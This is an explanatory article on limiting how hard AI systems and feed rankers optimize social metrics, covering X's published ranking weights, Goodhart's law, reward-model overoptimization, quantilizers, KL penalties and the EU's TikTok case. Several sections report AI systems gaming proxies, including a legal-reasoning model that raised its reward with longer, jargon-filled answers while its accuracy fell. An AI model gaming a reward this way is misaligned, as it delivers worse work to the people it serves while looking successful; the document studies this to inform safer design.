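# Limits on how hard AI systems may optimize social metrics

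## What a limit on optimization strength is

Social metrics are numbers, such as watch time, approval ratings and deliveries per hour, that stand for something people value in their common life. Social media feeds, chatbots and management software raise these numbers. Each metric tracks what people value only partly, so a system that pushes it far enough can raise the number at people's expense. One response is to choose a better metric. Another is to limit how hard, how fast or how far the system may push the existing one. AI safety researchers study a similar idea called mild optimization, which covers designs that aim for a good score rather than the highest possible one. Lawmakers and companies have set their own limits, such as caps on notifications and rules on warehouse quotas.

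### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, opens by default on a feed named "For You". The software behind it is a recommender system, which selects and orders the items a user sees, and X (2026) has published its code with a description of the steps. When a user opens the app, one component fetches recent posts from the accounts she follows. Another searches everyone else's posts for ones that match her past activity. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked. A neural network then takes her history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that she will like it, reply to it, linger on it, block its author, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

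score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The ranking system sorts posts by score and shows the top ones. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August 2026 code, describes a request that starts with a few thousand candidate posts and about sixty predictions for each. The system keeps fifty posts after scoring and shows 35 of them.

X also released the weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the chance that this particular viewer will take that action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On a typical post, the report term therefore subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Some readers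 divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

X makes a few adjustments after computing the weighted sum. For example, it lowers the score of each further post by the same author and multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. The weighted sum is still the core of the system, and it is not unique to X. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the same sequence of gathering, predicting, weighting and sorting as the common pattern of commercial recommenders.

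### A worked example

Suppose a system must choose whether to put an even-handed report on a town's housing plan or a furious opinion piece about it at the top of a resident's feed. It uses invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for "not interested". For the report, the system predicts a 10% chance that she likes it, a 1% chance that she replies and a 0.5% chance that she presses "not interested". For the opinion piece, it predicts 4%, 5% and 1.5%, respectively.

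Report: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 − 20 × 0.005 = 0.10

Opinion piece: 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 − 20 × 0.015 = 0.24

The opinion piece easily ranks above the report. She is less likely to like it and three times as likely to ask for less of the same, but she is also more likely to reply to it, perhaps to tell the author he is wrong. By assumption, if asked the next day which she would rather have seen, she would pick the report.

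The pair comes from an illustration in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, which compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. Its results suggest that such a reader would choose the sensational piece more often and enjoy it more, but would feel that her time was less well spent and be less willing to pay for the service or come back to it. So an objection to the winning post has to hold even if people enjoy it.

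*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values expressed by posts in the X feeds of 715 American users, collected in September and October 2024, with the values those users said they held. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their stated values moderately well (average correlation 0.302), but the values that the ranking amplified had a weak negative correlation with them (−0.150). Likes and reposts agreed with users' values, while replies agreed much less, and among Democrats replies went against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement recorded, but the code that Twitter released in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

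These correlations are small, and the replication's results were more favorable to the feed, with a very weak positive correlation for Republicans (0.037) and a negative one for Democrats (−0.199). The explanation based on replies fits the data, but nobody has tested it experimentally yet.

### Proxy, baseline and strength

Engagement is recorded user activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. A social metric like this becomes a proxy when a system maximizes it in place of what people actually want, as happens on X. Platforms have a practical reason to choose engagement, which "is easy to measure", as Epstein told Stanford HAI in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). It is harder to interpret, because a comment or share can come from irritation, or from impulsive scrolling that the user later regrets, as Cooper and Arnao point out in *Fixing the Feeds*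 (2025). The gap between a proxy and its purpose tends to widen as a system optimizes the proxy harder. Goodhart's law describes this tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target.

Optimization strength is how far a system moves its choices away from a baseline policy in order to raise its proxy. The baseline policy is the ordinary, trusted way of choosing. Suppose the baseline would put each of the two housing posts on top half the time. A ranker that puts the opinion piece on top 60 times in 100 has moved a little from the baseline, and one that puts it on top every time has moved as far as it can.

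Researchers have used more than one baseline for feeds. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users with a chronological feed of the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a random draw instead. If one account wrote 20 of the 100 posts by the accounts under study in some period, a user without preference-based recommendations would have a one-in-five chance of seeing a post from that account at each view. A separate term in the model represents how far the recommender shifts each user's exposure towards particular accounts.

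The same ranker can look mild compared with one baseline and aggressive compared with another, so a claim about its strength means little without a stated baseline. No baseline is neutral. A chronological feed, for example, favours whoever posts most, and Cooper and Arnao warn that such feeds reward "spammy" posting.

### Three separate decisions

Whoever runs an AI system that optimizes a social metric decides what to maximize, how hard to maximize it and how fast the objective may change. Public argument about "the algorithm" usually fails to distinguish these three decisions.

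The weights set the target. Cutting the invented reply weight from 10 to 2 gives the report a score of 0.02 and the opinion piece a score of −0.16, which reverses their order. This solves the problem, but someone has to know that replies are the misleading signal, and often nobody does.

A limit on strength leaves the weights as they are. If the ranker may put the opinion piece on top at most 60 times in 100, the average score of the top post falls from 0.24 to 0.184, not far above the 0.17 that the even-handed baseline would give. The user now sees the report first 40 times in 100 instead of never. The main advantage is that no one has to work out which signal was at fault. The drawback is that the limit also applies to a user the ranker has modeled perfectly, who would see the worse post first 40 times in 100.

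X's code has a setting that works somewhat like a control on optimization strength. After scoring posts, the code runs a final step that selects among them by balancing high scores against variety, and this one setting determines the balance. JOPR found it set to 0.65, where 1 would let the score dominate and values near 0 would favour variety.

A limit on how fast a weight may change is a separate matter. If the platform wants to double its reply weight from 10 to 20, a rule that allows a rise of at most 10% a month would spread the change over eight monthly steps, leaving time to notice trouble. Platforms adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of the 2023 release. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026, Mick, a private user, counts four changes since August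 to the "not interested" weight, which went from −43.2 to −55.72.

Measured in likes, the penalty fell from 86.4 to 78.7, because its own weight rose 29% while the weight of a like rose faster over the same months, from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the proportions between weights affect the order of posts, and a limit on how fast any single weight may change would not account for this.

### Kinds of limit

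Most of the limits in use or under discussion are of six kinds, and several apply well outside feeds.

| Kind of limit | A plain example |
|---|---|
| Bound on the maximized quantity | Viewing beyond 30 minutes a day adds nothing to a video's score |
| Ceiling on use | An app stops playing videos automatically after an hour |
| Feed without engagement ranking | A user switches to posts in order of time |
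| Slower changes of objective | A platform tests a new formula for a year before everyone gets it |
| Work-pace limit | A warehouse may not set a quota that leaves no time for breaks |
| Decision reserved for people | Software may flag a driver for dismissal, but a manager decides |

The line between target and strength is not always sharp, because removing a signal changes both. According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and its code includes a rule that excludes predicted replies from the ranking of posts with that label. He could not confirm that the rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. Such a rule changes the target because replies to bait stop counting as valuable. It also weakens the ranking, because two labelled posts that differ only in the replies they would draw would tie, and something other than predicted engagement would have to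 settle their order.

The variety setting is ambiguous in the same way, since variety can be seen as a second goal or as a limit on pursuing the first. A rough test for a limit on optimization strength is whether the rule would still constrain the platform if it switched to a better proxy. A ceiling on daily minutes would still apply, whereas a rule that removes replies from the formula would have no effect if the new formula didn't use them.

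### Questions to put to any limit

A limit on optimization strength often covers less than its name suggests. A cap on notifications, for example, does not limit time spent on the app. A rule on the scores of individual posts may also miss what users care about. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their news feeds as a whole, weighing balance and diversity.

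Outsiders may be unable to verify a limit on optimization strength even at X, which is unusually open. They can read the weights and run the ranker, but commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* immediately objected that they couldn't prove the public code is what X runs. Elon Musk, who controls X, had promised in July to invite outside reviewers to verify this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). *Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's expert report on recommender design, recommends that platforms publish their weights and the metrics by which they judge their own product teams. It also recommends that they keep a holdout group for at least 12 months and have the results independently audited. A holdout group is a set of users who stay on the old version of a system so that the effect of a change can be measured. Regulators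 can also demand evidence, and the European Commission has begun to test that power on an engagement-based feed in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026).

An operator can evade a cap on one signal by optimizing harder for a related one, or by moving the optimization from the feed to emails and alerts. Users evade limits too. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that people can use a published ranking formula to game the feed, so publishing it helps spammers as well as auditors.

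*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) suggests that a platform can limit how hard it optimizes engagement and lose little of it. In the paper's mathematical model, a platform offers two items at a time to users, most of whom prefer popular items while a few would get great value from niche ones. When that minority is small enough, showing only popular items maximizes engagement. Compared with that approach, a policy that starts with one item of each type and learns from the user's choices reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises the value users get by 53.4%.

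That figure assumes a platform that values the future nearly as much as the present. A platform that considers only the next click gives up 10.6% of engagement for a 29.3% gain in utility, and would presumably oppose the rule. The model is also much simpler than any real feed and considers only one remedy. Other limits can harm users. Cooper and Arnao cite research in which chronological feeds exposed people to more abuse and more untrustworthy material.

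## Why weaker optimization can give better results

Suppose a platform could gradually strengthen its ranking, from a random order to always showing the top-scoring post, and knew each post's true value to the user. At first, both the score and the true value of the posts shown would normally rise, because most posts that score badly, such as spam or posts in a language the user can't read, are bad posts. Once every post in contention scores well, the differences between their scores come more and more from errors. Strengthening the ranking further still raises the score, but true value levels off and, with some kinds of error, falls.

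This rise, peak and fall in true value illustrates Goodhart's law, and most of the case for mild optimization depends on it. If true value peaks before the proxy does, a system that stops short of the proxy's maximum serves people better than one that reaches it.

### When true value falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use an older taxonomy to separate the errors involved. The simplest is independent noise. If a score equals true value plus noise, and both follow bell curves, a higher score still means a higher true value on average, though less than the score suggests:

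expected value = average value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

When the noise varies as much as the value does, each extra point of score brings half a point of value. Value still rises with the score, so this kind of noise cannot produce a peak.

Stronger optimization makes results worse only if the score stops tracking the real goal at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Replies to a post may work similarly, indicating interest at ordinary numbers but a quarrel at very high ones.

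### Measuring the curve

Drawing the curve requires knowing the true value, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead took a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies.

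They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Throughout, they tracked the gold score against the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one.

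KL divergence is the average, over the choices the new system makes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each choice has become. With Q as the baseline and P as the new system,

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the baseline puts each of the two housing posts on top half the time, a ranker that puts the opinion piece on top 60 times in 100 has moved 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.02 nats, from the baseline. A ranker that always puts it on top has moved log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

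Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much each step away from the baseline helps at first, and β how quickly the damage builds up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. On the reinforcement-learning curve, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. A moderate overshoot therefore loses part of the gain, and only a large one leaves people worse off than no optimization would.

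The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more data improved the gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model did not worsen the overshoot, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

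These experiments used one family of models, with a neural network in place of people. Gao and colleagues note that the setup leaves out a second gap, between what labellers mark as better and what they want. In a feed, that gap may be the larger of the two.

### What later work added

The same pattern appears in training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of truth. The experiments also showed that fixing a known fault in a proxy can leave others in place, since correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not remove the overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

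True reward does not always peak and then fall as optimization gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. If a proxy overstates every item by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so optimizing it harder does no damage. The size of the error matters less than whether it is concentrated in the items that the optimizer favors.

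The worst case among these is an immediate decline, and *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports something close to it in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while the number of correct answers to 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. By the end of training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. Training software often reports KL as an average per word fragment, in which case the figure for a whole answer would be far higher. Even so, a low logged KL does not guarantee that the model has changed little.

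Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much pressure a proxy can bear given the data behind it. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Once the KL budget K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimization brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, so a hundredfold increase in data justifies a KL budget only 50% larger and raises the achievable gain by about 22%.

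The comparisons in the theorem come from the true reward, at worst with random noise added. Clicks and replies differ systematically from what users want, and collecting more of them won't correct that, so a large platform's billions of recorded clicks don't justify a generous optimization budget.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Gao and colleagues did predict parts of their curves, but only because they had a gold score to fit them to. Maier and colleagues' claim about the breaking point is reasonable outside the laboratory, but it also weakens their remedy, because someone who cannot locate that point cannot tell whether a given limit would stop optimization before or after it.

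### Choosing at random from the top

A quantilizer is a rule for limiting optimization that works even if nobody knows where the proxy fails. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score, keeps the top options that make up a fraction q of the baseline policy's probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its baseline probability. With q = 1 it follows the baseline, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer.

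Its guarantee takes three steps. The options in the top fraction have a combined baseline probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before (the option on the cut-off line may get less). If each option x carries some harm h(x), never below zero, then

expected harm = Σ P(x) h(x) ≤ Σ (Q(x) / q) h(x) = (1/q) × the baseline's expected harm

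Quantilization keeps harm down without anyone having to know what the harm is or which options cause it. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that it is the best of the strategies that keep harm down in this way.

An example with a thousand posts illustrates the guarantee. For 999 of them, the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and rise with the score, so the score ranks these posts correctly. The top-scoring post has a true value of −200; it might be a fraud that everyone clicks on. The baseline picks each post with equal probability.

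| Rule | Posts it may show | Expected harm from the fraud | Average value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,000 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 20 | −11 | 4.6 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 200 | −200 | 6.9 |

At q = 0.1, the 99 good posts add 9.4 to the average result and the fraud subtracts 2. At q = 0.01, the good posts are slightly better, but the quantilizer picks the fraud one time in ten. The expected harm rises in exact proportion to 1/q, so the bound is as tight as it can be in this example. The best setting is close to q = 0.2, with an average of about 8, and below roughly q = 0.04 the quantilizer does worse than random choice.

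The quantilizer makes every eligible post 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence is log(1/q). Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n, or 1.4 nats for n = 10, which is a little less than that of a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It has a similar guarantee that expected harm is at most n times the baseline's, because an option is at most n times as likely to appear among n draws as in a single draw.

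The harm bound does not cover benefits that the score misses. A flood warning that few people like or share might appear once in a thousand views under the baseline and never under a quantilizer. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) shows that some quantilizer offers the best guaranteed performance if the part of the true reward that the proxy omits has an upper limit. If that part has a lower limit but no upper one, either copying the baseline or maximizing the proxy offers a better guarantee. If it has neither, only copying the baseline offers any guarantee.

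Carey also ran quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxies. In one, a jumping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three tasks. They also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the robot task, at q = 0.01, but did slightly worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the programs only approximated the baseline from samples, and a real feed would have the same problem unless its baseline were as simple as a random draw.

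### Penalties and early stopping

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. The system maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence from the baseline

where β sets the price of moving away (it is unrelated to the β in the curves above). The best policy under this rule multiplies each option's baseline probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the housing example the two scores differ by 0.14, so a β of about 0.35 gives the opinion piece its 60 in 100. A smaller β lets the ranker go further. Unlike the quantilizer, the penalty takes account of how much the scores differ. Two posts with nearly equal scores stay close to their baseline shares, and a post with an enormous score can take over the feed.

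Early stopping is a second limit. It leaves the objective unchanged and ends training after a set number of steps, before the model has moved far. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, early stopping and the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score. The penalty made training settle sooner. At a given distance from the original model, it raised the proxy score but brought no measurable benefit in gold score. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

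"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" advises against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and a very small but well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior. A rule that set one KL limit for every platform would therefore be strict for some designs and loose for others.

Stopping early also requires an independent sign of when to stop. The legal model's developers could see accuracy falling because their questions had known answers. The nearest equivalent for a feed would be repeated user surveys, which are slower and much noisier. And a feed has no obvious last step, because platforms keep retraining and adjusting it.

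Developers can also pause optimization, collect new judgments, retrain the proxy and then continue. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, where β comes from their reinforcement-learning formula, so each further round adds less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later experiments in which retraining slowed overoptimization, also with smaller gains each time.

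### Goldilocks' Law

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a more general argument for restraint. In its model, a designer has a true reward for every possible outcome but can give an agent only limited information about it. The agent builds a proxy reward from that information, learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

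Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result whose value falls below a safety threshold, which they set between two reference points. The first is the value of the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the much lower value produced by a very capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal, since it may rearrange the world to suit that goal.

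Their first theorem gives the least information a proxy must contain about the true reward if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(threshold, floor)

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome if it tries. The floor is the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one with probability equal to the floor. Roughly, it measures how much information it takes to point to one safe outcome. The other factor is needed because any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the proxy has to list many alternatives.

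With a threshold of 0.5, a floor of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. A yes-or-no comparison conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons, whereas the largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments had 300,000.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether a similar one is. This assumption doesn't hold for people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that the requirement stays enormous if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. For a feed, the size of the bound depends on what counts as an outcome. A platform can show any given post whenever it likes, so attainability is close to 1 and the bound is small when the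 outcome is the post on top. But the bound could be very large if the outcome is the state of a town's politics after five years of ranked posts.

Goldilocks' Law, a result from Marklund and colleagues, bears most directly on limits. Their agent now incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and a number λ sets its optimization pressure. They prove that however little information the designer can pass on, some proxy and some λ above zero do better than the uninformed policies. The proof requires only that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others in the actual environment.

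The theorem is an existence result, so it does not specify the right amount of optimization pressure or the size of the improvement, which might be tiny. It also guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and a platform's engagement score need not be one. The theorem removes one objection to mild optimization by showing that a poor proxy is not always useless, but a regulator cannot derive a numerical limit from it.

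### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the baseline's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, then for any average proxy reward you choose, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence from the baseline as close to zero as you like. That policy may not improve true value at all, even though it scores well on the proxy and stays within the limit.

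A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by very occasionally producing an extreme reward. Suppose a proxy's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, so rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion tries. A policy that produces them 1% of the time adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 tries, it still adds at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Under a standard bell curve, the first policy would have a divergence of about 5,000 nats, so a KL limit would rule it out.

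Kwa and colleagues prove that light tails remove this loophole, because a KL limit then bounds how far the average can move. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true value rise without limit. They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for word sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by 0.026.

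That is reassuring about the loophole but less so about overoptimization, because Gao and colleagues saw true value fall with models of this general type. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because the errors were not independent, meaning that whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make an answer worse. The fraud among the thousand posts is an error of this kind.

A quantilizer is safer against heavy tails than a KL limit because it limits how much more likely each choice can become, while a KL limit restrains only the average change across all choices. The first move in the example makes a rare event ten million times as likely, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 allows at most a factor of ten. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that accepts only rewards above a threshold, which closely resembles a quantilizer. When the errors in the reward are independent of true value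 and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold far enough returns true value to the baseline level, so the optimization does neither good nor harm.

Whether a feed has heavy-tailed errors depends on what it maximizes. X's ranking score multiplies each weight by a probability, so no single term can exceed its weight and the total has a ceiling. A platform that maximized a post's eventual number of shares would have no such protection, because a few posts spread far more widely than the rest.

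### From one decision to millions

Taylor's guarantee covers a single choice. A large feed makes an immense number of choices, and how well the guarantee holds across them depends on how the harms combine. If each showing of the fraud does separate damage, the same bound applies to the total harm. In 10 million views, random choice shows the fraud about 10,000 times and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 shows it about 100,000 times, which is the tenfold increase the guarantee allows. For a user who scrolls through 35 different posts in a sitting, the chance of seeing it rises from 3.5% to 35%.

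The guarantee fails when harm comes from a pattern. If a particular post badly affects a user only when it appears on ten visits in a row, ten separate quantilizers with q = 0.1 make that ten billion times as likely as the baseline does. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle poorly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to series of decisions and shows that the calculation remains practical, but it assumes that harms are independent. Outrage that builds up over weeks would probably violate that assumption.

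Small departures from the baseline also add up across people. In a town of 10,000 residents, a limit might let the ranker show each resident the opinion piece first 60% of the time, compared with 50% under the baseline. This is a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats per resident. Under the baseline, about 5,000 residents would see the opinion piece first, with a standard deviation of 50. If the ranker uses the full limit, about 6,000 will, which is 20 standard deviations higher and would practically never happen by chance. The total KL divergence across the town is about 200 nats. A limit on each user's feed therefore still allows strong optimization of the town as a whole. The same applies when several apps, each within its own limit, push one person in the same direction.

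The baseline has to be reasonably harmless too. If 50 of the thousand posts were frauds worth −200 and all of them scored at the top, random choice would already cause an average of 10 points of harm per view. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would show a fraud half the time and cause an average of 100. People seeking attention can also make the baseline more harmful, for example by flooding a chronological feed with posts.

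The theorems above treat the baseline as fixed, but a feed changes the people it serves, and their later behavior becomes its new data. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, put this loop into a mathematical model. Users hold opinions on several topics and influence one another, while a recommender earns a reward for matching their opinions, which stands for engagement. It pays penalties for polarization, for moving opinions away from where they would settle without it, and for strong recommendations. Leaving out the model's smaller terms and giving every user the same weights, the model is well behaved if

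drift penalty + polarization penalty > (engagement weight)² / (4 × penalty on strong recommendations)

The condition depends on the square of the engagement weight, so doubling that weight requires four times as much drift and polarization penalty. When the condition fails, the recommender's best strategy may push opinions ever further from where they started, or there may be no best strategy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a feed that fails it may still be stable. Mariano and Frasca used invented examples and no platform data, and opinions in their model follow simple linear rules. The model adds to the single-choice theory a reason to set the limit relative to the engagement weight, since a penalty that keeps one feed stable may be too weak for another with twice the weight.

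## Limits on what a feed may maximize, and how to check them

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for online platforms. The feed recommends more of whatever a user watches and likes. The Commission objects to the "rabbit holes" this can create, which are long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. It alleges two failures. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) links one to Article 34, which requires large platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create, and the other to Article 35, which requires them to reduce those risks by effective means.

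Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports officials as saying that such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. Deleting illegal videos would therefore not solve the problem, and the case is about how the feed ranks videos. The officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking, and that they knew of no similar action elsewhere.

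According to the Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on preferences that users state explicitly, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. Disabling viewing time would be the most drastic change. The Commission found that the feed gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something, so a person who presses "not interested" but lingers on the next such video may keep getting more.

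TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The findings are not final, and TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing before any decision. A confirmed breach could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Ways to bound a ranker

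Disabling viewing time removes a signal from the ranking. A regulator could instead cap the signal's influence, limit how often similar items appear, or require the platform to choose at random among items that score well enough. The table applies these rules to the two posts about a town's housing plan, with the same invented weights as before: 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for "not interested".

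| Rule | Score of the report | Score of the opinion piece | Opinion piece on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.24 | Always |
| Replies removed from the formula | 0.00 | −0.26 | Never |
| Reply weight capped at 7 | 0.07 | 0.09 | Always |
| Reply weight capped at 6 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Never |
| Replies add at most 0.10 to any score | 0.10 | −0.16 | Never |
| No opinion piece on top twice in a row | 0.10 | 0.24 | Every other visit |
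| Random choice between the two | 0.10 | 0.24 | Half the time |

Removing a signal mainly changes what the feed maximizes, but it also weakens the ranking slightly because it leaves some posts tied. It can also discard useful information. For example, removing replies as a signal would do this in a gardening group where replies are mostly friendly advice.

A cap on a signal's weight also changes the target, and for any one user the change is abrupt. The order of the two posts flips when the reply weight falls below 6.5, so a cap of 7 does nothing and a cap of 6 has the same effect as a ban. Across millions of users, the flips would happen at different weights, so the overall change would be smoother. The cap also has to apply to the ratio between weights. If a law only capped each weight at 5, X could divide all its published weights by 50 and leave every post in the same order.

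Capping what a signal can contribute to a score comes closer to mild optimization. For example, predicted viewing might count up to 30 minutes a day and add nothing beyond that. The ranker works as before until it reaches the cap, after which other signals decide the ranking and a video that would hold the user for another hour earns no extra score for doing so. The cap both changes the target and limits how strongly the ranker optimizes it, and it does so at the extremes, where a proxy is most likely to go wrong. Choosing the cap is difficult, since 30 minutes may be too little for a film student and too much for someone who can't sleep.

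A limit on repetition restricts how hard a feed can optimize any formula, including one with a better proxy. TikTok already has such a limit, which it calls dispersion. Isola describes it as a set of models that avoid runs of similar videos on themes that may become harmful when viewed repeatedly. TikTok's 2025 risk report says only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", without stating how much repetition the models allow. The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. According to Martin, it also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while.

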